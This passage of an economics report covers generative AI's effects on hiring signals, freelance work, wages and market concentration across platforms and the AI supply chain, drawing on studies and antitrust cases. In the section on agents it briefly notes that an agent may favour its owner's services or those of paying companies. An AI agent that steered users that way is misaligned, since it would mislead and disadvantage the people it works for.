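Some of the harm occurs even if the number of jobs stays the same. Axios quotes an executive at the job site Indeed as saying that employers take almost 25 percent longer to fill a job than before the pandemic. If vacancies stay open longer because employers are sorting through applications, people also stay unemployed longer.

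### When everyone can write a good application

Employers used to learn something from a carefully written application because it took effort. Suppose a tailored application improves a programmer's prospects by enough to justify an hour of work. A good programmer quickly sees what the job needs and can write one in half an hour, but a weak programmer would need two hours and so sends a generic text. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the job involves no writing. Economists call this signalling, following Michael Spence's work in the 1970s. A chatbot can write a tailored application for either programmer in seconds, so employers can no longer use the application to judge who is better.

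In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written proposals on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short proposal. They measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job description. Before chatbots, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs for which bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals also predicted who would finish the job successfully. After chatbots spread, tailoring lost this predictive value, and employers became much less willing to pay extra for it.

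To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market. Freelancers differ in ability and in the lowest pay they will accept for a job. Each sets a price and decides how much effort to put into the proposal, and abler freelancers find this effort easier. Employers can't see ability, so they infer it from the proposal and the freelancer's profile and weigh it against the price. Galdin and Silbert estimated the model with data from before chatbots, then simulated the same market without written proposals.

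In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fall by 5 percent, and the share of jobs that employers fill falls by 1.5 percent.

Able freelancers lose out because employers who can't recognise ability choose more by price. More able people tend to need somewhat higher pay, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they can't easily underbid less able freelancers. Employers can't learn much from profiles, which explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. They hardly benefit from the lower wages, because they also get worse work. Chatbots can therefore push down pay even when they do none of the work and almost as many jobs are available.

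These results come from a simulation in which proposals become completely useless and employers have no new way to judge people. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) examined what happened when Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Their data cover 5.8 million bids for programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023. Only people with more expensive memberships could use the tool, so the researchers could compare how proposals changed for people with and without access.

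Access to the tool made proposals more tailored, with smaller gains for people who already wrote tailored ones. The link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then weakened by 52 percent. It also weakened for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which proposals had used it, so people who put effort into writing a good proposal themselves benefited less from doing so.

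Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between employers' replies and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past work and reviews on the site, grew by 22 percent. This partly protects employers but hurts newcomers, who have no past work to show. Newcomers already faced heavy competition, with about 51 bids for the average job on the site.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires or in wages. This doesn't refute Galdin and Silbert's model, because the tool weakened the signal without removing it, employers found a partial replacement, and the data end five months after the launch. But the 19 and 14 percent figures remain predictions about an extreme case, and nobody has observed losses of that size.

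Employers can look for signals that applicants still can't easily mass-produce. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10 percent of a job before offering the rest. Greenhouse lets each job seeker mark one application a month as their "dream job". Royle reports Chait's claim that employers hire these applicants at about five times the usual rate. Part of the difference is probably because people choose jobs that suit them well. The feature also can't create more jobs, so if everyone used it, the average chance in the earlier example would still be 67 percent.

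### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Freelance websites also show whether there is less work to compete for. Clients can stop buying a service immediately, without dismissing anyone, so the effects of chatbots should appear there sooner than in ordinary employment.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance website, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers and editors with freelancers in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was roughly $10. Designers and artists lost about as much after the release of image generators in 2022.

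Highly rated and experienced freelancers also lost work, and may have lost more than others. Large companies, by contrast, mostly cut junior hiring. One possible reason for the difference is that a client who used to pay extra for a skilled writer could now get acceptable text from ChatGPT, whereas a company still needs senior staff to supervise and coordinate work.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a much larger decline. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that were easy to automate fell by 21 percent relative to posts for jobs that required more manual effort, and posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Their study counted job posts, while Hui and colleagues counted the jobs each freelancer got. If posts fall by a fifth and a fifth of freelancers leave, those who stay get as many jobs as before. Hui and colleagues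 saw only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so they would have missed those who had closed their accounts.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Teutloff and co-authors, who found that in fields that complement AI, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices.

These early studies cover models far weaker than today's. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, extend the evidence to mid-2026. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers complement each other. They compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients request on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

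In 43 of 63 categories, shares of work on Upwork changed as one would expect if ChatGPT were replacing freelancers, with work that people often do with ChatGPT losing share and other work gaining it. The remaining 20 went the other way. Web development lost the most share in the year to mid-2026, although it accounts for less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations. This may be because people who build websites with AI use specialised coding tools.

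Job posts that involve AI have budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts in the same category and month. This helps freelancers who can do such work, but the projects often combine several skills, so a writer who has lost her clients can't necessarily take them on.

### The tool that lowers the price

Many freelancers use the same chatbots that reduce demand for their work. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Of these, 21 used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of the 16 thought it would replace other people, such as beginners or those who did not keep their skills up to date.

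Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have it too, the price of the work falls. One man described an unwritten rule in his community against designing a logo for less than $5. Designers now charge $1 to $3. Another freelancer said clients offer her less because they could "do this with AI, too". Clients can say this in a negotiation whether or not AI would do the job well.

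If ten designers share 100 logo orders a week at $5 each, they earn an average of $50. If the price falls to $2, they earn $20 each, and they would need 250 orders between them to earn $50 again. AI lets them design that many logos, but it doesn't bring in more customers. A designer who refuses to use AI is still worse off than those who use it, because she has to accept the same lower price and works more slowly.

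Hasan's interviews illustrate how this can happen but don't measure how common it is. Most of the participants were students, only three described pressure on prices directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The man who described the logo prices blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design templates and AI.

He had responded by switching from graphic design to academic writing, which chatbots can also do.

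### Crowding into other occupations

Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yiu and co-authors, who found that freelancers more exposed to AI shifted away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, although skills tied to one field made this harder. Call-centre workers who change jobs, by contrast, often end up in similar work for less pay.

Chatbots may also make it easier to switch occupations. OpenAI found that 43.5 percent of the work-related ChatGPT messages it could match to an occupation's tasks involved an occupation other than the user's own. A displaced copywriter, for example, may be able to do some bookkeeping with a chatbot. This helps people who need a new occupation but exposes those already in it to more competitors.

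There is hardly any direct evidence on how displaced workers affect pay in the occupations they enter. The effect could be large but hard to detect. Suppose 100,000 office workers become shop assistants, joining 4 million already in the job, and that pay has to fall by 1 percent for shops to employ 1 percent more people. Pay then falls by 2.5 percent. This is less than a normal year's wage growth, so few shop assistants would connect it with chatbots. Yet the 4 million together lose about as much as the 100,000 newcomers earn. If a minimum wage prevents the cut, some people can't find a job.

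The evidence of crowding among young people is indirect. They may be moving into less exposed occupations, which would fit both the payroll records and the absence of a jump in graduate unemployment, but other explanations are possible. The high underemployment rate suggests that many graduates compete for jobs with people who have no degree.

So far, this doesn't seem to have pushed many of those people into unemployment. The Cleveland Fed researchers found that the unemployment gap between young people with and without a degree had narrowed, when it should have widened if many were being pushed out of work. Less educated workers could still be losing pay or better jobs.

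It is too early to tell from graduates' employment whether AI is changing which subjects students choose. Most students who finished a four-year degree in summer 2026 started it in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Some will have changed subject since, but the first large group to start university after ChatGPT's release will graduate in 2027.

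## What earlier digital platforms show about concentration

Workers could face more competition while the companies that supply chatbots face less. One or two companies do most of the business in many markets for digital platforms, the services through which people search, shop, install apps or order rides. Courts and economists have studied how these companies ended up with so few rivals, though not all of the explanations apply to chatbots.

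### Why digital markets concentrate

Software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. If a service costs $100 million a year to develop and $1 a year to run for each user, a firm with 50 million users spends $3 per user a year, while a rival with 5 million spends $21. The larger firm can make a profit at prices that would cause the smaller one to lose money.

Network effects add to this advantage. They arise when a service becomes more useful to each person as others use it, as a social network does. On a marketplace, more sellers attract more buyers, who in turn attract more sellers. A small lead can then grow until one firm has nearly all the users, which economists call tipping.

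Suppose 100 friends use two messaging apps that work equally well, 55 of them on A and 45 on B. Each friend on the same app is worth 10 cents a month, so A is worth about $1 more. Every month a fifth of each app's users get a new phone and choose again, and they all pick A. After a year, B has

45 × 0.8^12 ≈ 3

users left. B now adds a feature worth $5 a month to everyone. At the start this would have won B the market. A year later, A's 94 extra users are worth $9.40 a month, so nobody leaves A alone, although all 100 friends would be about $5 better off if they moved together.

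The market may not tip if people use both apps, which economists call multi-homing. Someone with both can reach all 100 friends and has no reason to delete B.

Firms can also learn from their users' behaviour, and users who leave may lose their purchase history or have to learn a new system. Default placement can also discourage switching. Many people never change their phone's default search engine, although doing so takes less than a minute.

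### Google's payments for default placement

Before it had a monopoly, Google displaced AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos by making a better search engine, as even Sandeep Vaheesan, a critic of the company, accepts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). But it then paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021, according to Mehta (2025) in *United States v. Google LLC*.

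In 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive contracts. Those contracts covered access points that accounted for about half of all US search queries. Google's market share rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020. Its 2020 share alone contributed more than 7,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. That is over four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

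Mehta describes a cycle in which default placement brought Google more queries, which gave it more data on what people click and more advertising revenue. The data improved its results, and the revenue paid for the next round of default contracts. In an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for in one week, 4.8 percent appeared only on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and 93 percent only on Google, which left Bing with no clicks to learn from for most rare searches.

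It is harder to establish how much of Google's share the defaults explain. Mehta found that the contracts contributed significantly, but so did Google's quality and Microsoft's late move to mobile phones. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), a field experiment by Hunt Allcott and co-authors, helps to separate these causes. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But a third of the Google users who accepted money to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it, and many people whose default the researchers switched to Bing never switched back. Some people apparently prefer Google because they have hardly used anything else, and default payments help to keep them from trying alternatives.

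In September 2025, Mehta banned exclusive contracts, limited default deals to one year and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default search engine. He reasoned that if the payments stopped, Apple and others would probably keep Google as the default because it was still the best search engine. Google would then keep the same traffic and save billions of dollars, while phone makers and small browser developers would lose income. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that the remedy leaves the central conduct in place. Allcott and co-authors estimate that sharing Google's click data with Microsoft would have a limited effect on market shares, so the data-sharing order may achieve less than Mehta hoped.

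The judgment runs for six years and also applies to chatbots. For example, Google may not require phone makers to install its Gemini chatbot in order to get its app store. In his *Memorandum Opinion* on the final terms (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Mehta named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their status as qualified competitors. He also said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover (Cloudwards, *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*).

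Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to end the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants it to overturn the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to get courts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The latest concerned Google's advertising tools, another market in which a judge had found an illegal monopoly. If one or a few companies come to dominate AI markets, this record suggests that courts may take years to find a monopoly and then do little to reduce it.

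### App stores and Amazon

Most people carry an iPhone or an Android phone, rarely both. A developer who wants to reach iPhone owners therefore has to accept Apple's terms, however good Google's are. For years both companies charged a standard commission of 30 percent on digital sales, though they lowered it for small developers in 2021.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and Google in 2020. A jury found in 2023 that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps. A judge rejected most of Epic's case against Apple but ordered Apple to let developers link to payment pages outside their apps. Apple then charged 12 or 27 percent on those outside purchases (Tsai 2026, *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*). Processing a card payment costs roughly 3 percent, so a developer who paid the 27 percent rate saved almost nothing by leaving Apple's payment system.

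The courts held Apple in contempt for this, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to review the finding (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). The Court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. In the meantime, Apple collects nothing on purchases through outside links in the United States (Indie Tooling, 2026, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*). Apple has proposed charging 5 to 15 percent (Moon, 2026, *Apple proposes taking a 5-to-15 percent cut from external App Store payments*).

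Google settled with Epic in November 2025 and later announced that it would cut its app store fee from 30 to 20 percent, according to Engadget's *Google ends its 30 percent app store fee*. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, Google now takes 10 percent on subscriptions and on a developer's first $1 million a year, and charges a separate fee for using its payment system (Google, 2026). The cost of running an app store did not fall by a third when Google settled, so the old rate probably owed a good deal to developers' lack of alternatives.

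Sellers on Amazon are in a similar position. A US House subcommittee reported in 2020 that Amazon had 2.3 million active outside sellers, and cited a survey in which 37 percent of sellers had no other source of income. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued Amazon in 2023, alleges that many sellers pay it close to half of their revenue. That share overstates Amazon's power over them, because the fees include storage and delivery. If a seller pays Amazon $20 on a $40 sale and $8 of that is for delivery, which she would have to pay somebody for anyway, the dispute is about the other $12.

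The FTC also alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. If so, a seller who raises her Amazon price to cover the fees has to raise it on other websites too, and a marketplace that charges lower fees cannot attract buyers with lower prices. Amazon denies breaking the law, and the trial had not started as of September 2026.

### What users and small firms gained

The same marketplace gave small sellers access to customers they could hardly have reached alone. Outside sellers' share of the value of goods sold on Amazon rose from 3 percent in 1999 to 58 percent in 2018, by the company's own figures. Many new shops can therefore start selling even when a few marketplaces dominate, although the shops then depend on those marketplaces.

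Users also get valuable services for free. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers used online choice experiments to ask Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services. The median for going without all search engines for a year was about $17,500. Someone who lost only Google could still use Bing, so this figure measures the value of having any search engine rather than what people gain from Google's dominance.

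Dominance is not always permanent. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) reports that three-quarters of internet users had adopted the Netscape browser within four months of its launch in 1994. Microsoft then included its own browser, Internet Explorer, in Windows for free and restricted Netscape's distribution. Netscape, which had to earn money from its browser, could not survive this. Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer around 2012, even though Internet Explorer was still the default on Windows.

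Netscape lost its lead in browsers to Microsoft, which was already rich from Windows, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer later lost its lead to Google, which was already rich from search. Users eventually got a better browser, but these changes in leadership are less encouraging for small newcomers than they first appear.

### Superstar firms and the labour share

Concentration can lower the labour share even if no firm changes how it treats its workers. Suppose one firm pays 60 percent of its value added to workers, and a more productive firm pays 30 percent. If they are the same size, the labour share of the industry is 45 percent. If the productive firm grows until it produces 80 percent of the value added, the labour share becomes

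0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 percent.

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and co-authors used US census data from 1982 to 2012 to show that the labour share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated. It fell mainly because business moved to firms that already had a low labour share, and it hardly changed in the typical firm. The study covers six broad sectors, including manufacturing and retail, so it is evidence about large firms in general more than about platforms.

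Economists disagree about whether this concentration is harmful. Customers may have moved to superstar firms because they offered lower prices or better products, in which case concentration is a result of competition. Or these firms may have used their size to raise prices. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average mark-up of US listed firms, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. James Traina objected that their measure leaves out marketing and management costs, which have become a larger share of firms' spending. When he included them, he found that mark-ups had risen much less.

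Researchers also disagree about how to measure concentration. When a national chain opens a shop in a town with two local ones, national concentration rises, but the town's customers can choose from three shops instead of two. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors found that local concentration in the United States fell in many industries while national concentration rose. For online services, which people can use from anywhere, the national figure is usually more relevant.

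### Platforms' power over pay

A platform that workers cannot easily leave can pay them less. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Arindrajit Dube and co-authors measured this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks. They found a labour supply elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a client who cut pay by 10 percent would get only about 1 percent less work done. This is surprisingly low for a website where anyone can switch to another task in seconds. Clients hold this power because they set the pay, but the study does not show that they use all of it.

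On ride-hailing platforms, pay can also be low because almost anyone with a car can join. Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle studied Uber's fare changes in US cities. After a fare increase, drivers earned more per hour at first, but the gain disappeared within about eight weeks. Higher fares led to more driving per passenger, so each driver spent more time waiting. Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber, but the result is what one would expect when it is so easy to become a driver.

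Uber's share of the fare is better evidence of its own power. Reuben Binns and co-authors at Oxford University analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, its median share rose from 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, fell. The drivers volunteered their data, and there was no comparison group without the algorithm, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But if drivers could easily have moved to a rival that took less, Uber would have found it harder to raise its share.

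These platforms need workers and, to some extent, compete for them. A chatbot supplier doesn't need the workers its product replaces, so it has no direct control over their pay. It influences their pay through the price it charges their employers, and that price acts like the ceiling on wages in Restrepo's model.

### What carries over to chatbots

High fixed costs clearly carry over, because a leading model costs a great deal to develop. Chatbots are also expensive to run, but larger firms keep their advantage. If the service in the first example cost $20 per user to run instead of $1, the larger firm would spend a total of $22 per user and the smaller one $40, still a gap of $18. Chan and colleagues argue that running costs favour companies that own chips and data centres or can subsidise a chatbot from other profits. They expect a few providers to dominate the industry.

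Network effects are much weaker for chatbots. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a letter gains nothing directly from the millions of others who use it. The 10 cents per friend in the messaging example becomes zero, so a chatbot that is $5 better can win customers one at a time, even against a rival with 97 percent of the market. Many people also use several chatbots for different purposes. Both facts make it less likely that one company will take the whole market.

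Indirect network effects could still develop, especially with agents. If shops and software companies adapt their systems to the agent with the most users, that agent becomes more useful, much as Amazon's buyers attract sellers.

Learning from users seems to have mattered less for chatbots so far than it did for search engines. Mehta cites an OpenAI estimate that ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the US market in December 2024, while Anthropic's Claude had 3 percent. Yet by July 2026 Chan and colleagues counted Anthropic among the three main providers of leading models. A search engine that far behind would have lacked the clicks it needed to catch up. Models learn mostly from text that already exists, so a newcomer can build a good one before it has many users. Learning from users may matter more as companies train agents on records of real work. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*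 lists such data feedback loops among the risks of lasting dominance, but it also finds that prices have fallen and the leading models change every few months.

The advantage of being the default product should carry over to chatbots in part. Google has built Gemini into Android and Chrome, and Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows and Office. Chan and colleagues doubt that this will lock people in, because any browser can open any chatbot. But Netscape lost to Internet Explorer, the Windows default, even though people could still download Netscape. ChatGPT, however, reached 100 million monthly users in two months without being the default on any phone, so a product that is much better than what people have evidently doesn't need to be the default. Defaults may matter more once the leading chatbots are about equally good.

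Switching costs may be the strongest mechanism of concentration when the customers are employers. A person can try another chatbot in a minute, but a company may have connected an agent to its customer records, checked it for security and trained its staff to supervise it. Moving to another supplier means repeating much of this work. If the company has also dismissed the people who did the job, it cannot quickly return to them when the supplier raises its price.

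## How concentrated the supply of AI is

High switching costs let an AI supplier raise its price, but how far depends on how many other suppliers its customers could turn to. An AI agent needs a model, the model runs on computers that often belong to a cloud company, and those computers need specialised chips. The number of competing firms differs greatly between these layers.

### Chips and cloud computing

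The layers of the AI supply chain furthest from the user are the most concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000. TSMC in Taiwan does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's processor to its memory, and that market scores 8,100. Three companies make all the high-speed memory for AI chips, and that market scores 4,174.

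Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, and this share alone adds 86² = 7,396 to the index. The OECD puts Nvidia's share at 90 percent, but that figure is for 2023 and covers only graphics processors, one kind of accelerator. When Korinek and Vipra surveyed the industry in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Google already designed its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft were developing theirs. Such chips give the largest companies some protection from Nvidia's prices, but these companies still need a manufacturer such as TSMC.

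Cloud computing is less concentrated. The three largest providers had 63 percent of the world market in 2025, and Akimitsu puts the index at 1,410. This figure covers all cloud services, including ordinary data storage, so concentration in AI computing could be higher or lower.

A monopoly in one layer raises the price of AI more when that layer makes up a larger share of the total cost. If chips account for half the cost of running a model, a 20 percent rise in chip prices makes the model 10 percent more expensive to run. China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price would barely make the chip more expensive. The danger is losing the supply altogether, because those chips can't be made without it. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

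### Why the model market looks both fragmented and concentrated

Akimitsu's concentration index for AI models is only about 490 when based on the number of models each developer releases, and about 1,150 when based on use on OpenRouter, the service that connects customers to many models. Other measures give very different results.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 percent of the AI-agent market, according to *AI agents*, an opinion that France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published in July 2026. The opinion's summary doesn't define this share, but it seems to refer to users. Measured by business spending, Anthropic had 40 percent of the market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, according to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, cited in the think tank Brookings' *What happens when AI companies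 compete with their customers?* (2026). In the United States, ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the chatbot market in December 2025, according to Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026).

These shares are enough to calculate a minimum for the index. It is lowest when the leading firms are equally large, so three firms with 84 percent between them give at least

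3 × 28² = 2,352.

| Market | What the figure measures | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Releases in 2025 | Not available | About 490 |
| Models | Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19 percent for the largest firm | About 1,150 |
| Models for businesses | Spending, late 2025 | 40, 27 and 21 percent | At least 2,770 |
| AI agents | Probably users, July 2026 | Over 84 percent for three firms | At least 2,352 |
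| Chatbots in the US | Market share, December 2025 | About 75 percent for ChatGPT | At least 5,625 |
| AI coding tools | Market share, early 2026 | Over 70 percent for three firms | At least 1,633 |

Counting releases gives an unused model the same weight as the one behind ChatGPT. Suppose ten developers release one model each. The concentration index is 1,000 when measured by releases. If three-quarters of users choose the same model and the rest divide equally among the other nine, the index is about 5,700 when measured by users.

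OpenRouter measures use, but its customers are unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. A company that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in its data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's figures, partly because the figures over-represent models that are hard to get elsewhere.

Market shares also depend on whether they measure use or spending, because prices differ. Chinese models accounted for about 66 percent of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, while Menlo estimates that three American companies received 88 percent of business spending. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as other models, 66 percent of the tokens would bring in only about 16 percent of the revenue.

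For an employer that wants to automate office work, business spending is probably the most relevant measure. An index of 2,770 is roughly what a market of three or four equal firms would have. That is highly concentrated, but a customer unhappy with one supplier still has others to choose from.

### More developers and lower prices

The OECD's 2026 brief offers the best evidence that these suppliers still compete. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models available rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, prices for a given quality of model fell by nearly 80 percent.

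The OECD also tracked which developers offered the best model at any given price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer usually held that position for only a few months.

The number of developers is weak evidence of competition, because 44 of the 47 could have hardly any customers. The fall in prices is stronger evidence, though even a monopolist usually lowers its price somewhat when its costs fall. Suppliers may also be selling at a loss to win customers. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which left little to pay for developing them.

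Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make it cheaper to use AI. An agent reads files, tries something, checks the result and tries again, so it uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but an agent needs 20 times as many tokens, the cost of the task becomes

0.2 × 20 = 4

times what it was. The OECD warns that the total cost of AI could rise in this way, especially for companies that use it on a large scale. The agent may be worth the extra money if it completes work that the chatbot only helped with.

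### Easier to enter than to grow

The French opinion helps explain how dozens of new developers can coexist with three dominant ones. A start-up can build an agent on another company's model instead of paying to train its own. The Autorité de la concurrence therefore finds that it is easier to start selling agents than to start developing models, but that expanding an agent business is much harder than starting one.

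A new company has to pay to attract users, while Google and Microsoft can make their agents the default in products people already have. Large companies also have data from those products, and some own a search engine that can supply an agent with information. The advantage in data matters less for specialised agents, which can do well with a small amount of good data.

Running costs are another obstacle. An agent that becomes popular needs a lot of computing power straight away, and a start-up without rich investors may be unable to pay for it.

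The Autorité also worries about people becoming dependent on an agent. The agent keeps a history of what its user likes and has done before, which makes it more useful but also harder to leave. It may favour its owner's services, or those of companies that pay for a recommendation. Less than 5 percent of traffic to online shops now comes from AI agents, but the Autorité says this could reach 20 to 25 percent by 2030. Shops would then depend on agents much as sellers depend on Amazon.

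These are risks, and the Autorité has not found that any of the three companies broke the law. It thinks it is too early to predict how the market will develop.

### Why the number of suppliers might fall

Korinek and Vipra accept that competition between model developers was fierce when they wrote, but doubt that it will last. Social networks and other digital platforms also had many competitors at first. Most lost money, but investors kept funding them because each hoped to own the winner. Eventually the losses became too large, and the one or few firms that survived could raise their prices. If AI is following the same path, today's low prices are what one would expect before the market becomes concentrated.

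The main reason to expect the supply of AI to be concentrated is the cost of training. Spending on computing power for a leading model grew about threefold per year. Suppose the industry has $60 billion a year left from customers' payments after running costs, and developing a leading model costs $10 billion a year. The market can then support six developers. If the development cost triples to $30 billion while the available money doubles to $120 billion, the market can support only four, and after another such year, only two. If the available money also triples, it can still support six. The number of developers therefore depends on whether the available money grows as fast as development costs, which Korinek and Vipra consider an open question.

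User data could also help the leading developer, but Korinek and Vipra, too, think it matters less for chatbots than for earlier platforms. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that a lagging developer can catch up if each additional conversation improves a model less than the previous conversation did.

A newer argument is that AI helps to develop AI. A company with better models than its rivals can write code and run experiments faster, which gives it a better next model. If the leader does 18 months' worth of research in a year and its closest rival does 15, the leader's advantage grows by three months a year. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without people might leave every competitor behind.

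The evidence so far is mixed. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The OECD found that leads last only months, which also suggests that AI-assisted research had not yet allowed one company to pull away. But all the leading companies can use AI in their research, so it may put the whole group further ahead of everyone else before any one of them pulls ahead of the others.

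### Partnerships with cloud companies

Even if several developers survive, they may not be fully independent. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company could use such a deal to control a developer that depends on it for computing power, particularly if the cloud company also builds models.

Barnett, a law professor, thinks partnerships like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI are more likely to help competition than harm it. OpenAI was good at developing models but lacked the money and data centres it needed, and Microsoft had both. Without the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft committed, OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up. Barnett sees the partnership as an efficient division of labour that created a competitor to Google.

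The deal's later history supports Barnett's case. At first, OpenAI had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft. From January 2025, it only had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply that computing, and in October 2025 the two companies dropped that requirement too. By then OpenAI had also signed deals with Google and others. Microsoft evidently could not, or did not want to, keep OpenAI dependent on it.

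OpenAI could renegotiate because it had become very valuable and other cloud companies wanted its business, but a smaller developer may not be able to do the same. A cloud company that owns part of a rival also loses less when customers choose that rival, so it has less reason to compete hard for them. The Autorité therefore wants competition authorities to watch investments by large technology companies in developers of competing agents.

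### Open-weight models

A customer can avoid the leading suppliers by using an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Many hosting companies can then offer the same model and undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running it.

Open-weight models limit what other suppliers can charge. Suppose an open-weight model can do a task for $2, and a closed model does it slightly better, saving the customer $1 in corrections. The closed model's supplier can't charge more than $3, even if it has no other competitor. If the open-weight model fails so often that using the closed model saves $20 in corrections per task, the supplier can charge up to $22. Open-weight models therefore protect customers best in routine work, where a somewhat weaker model is good enough.

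Longpre and colleagues analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell sharply. Among models less than a year old, Chinese organisations had 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Longpre and colleagues warn that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new period of concentration.

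Downloads don't show how much work a model does, because one download may serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers. According to Brookings, programmers at large companies make little use of Chinese open-weight models, while start-ups use them more. Brookings describes one such model, GLM-5, as similar to American models at coding and much cheaper.

Open-weight models also depend on developers being willing to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta did so partly because it earns its money from advertising and was behind in AI. A developer that catches up may decide to charge for its models. Governments or developers may also stop the release of very capable models for safety reasons, since nobody can withdraw a model after people have downloaded it.

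### When a supplier competes with its customers

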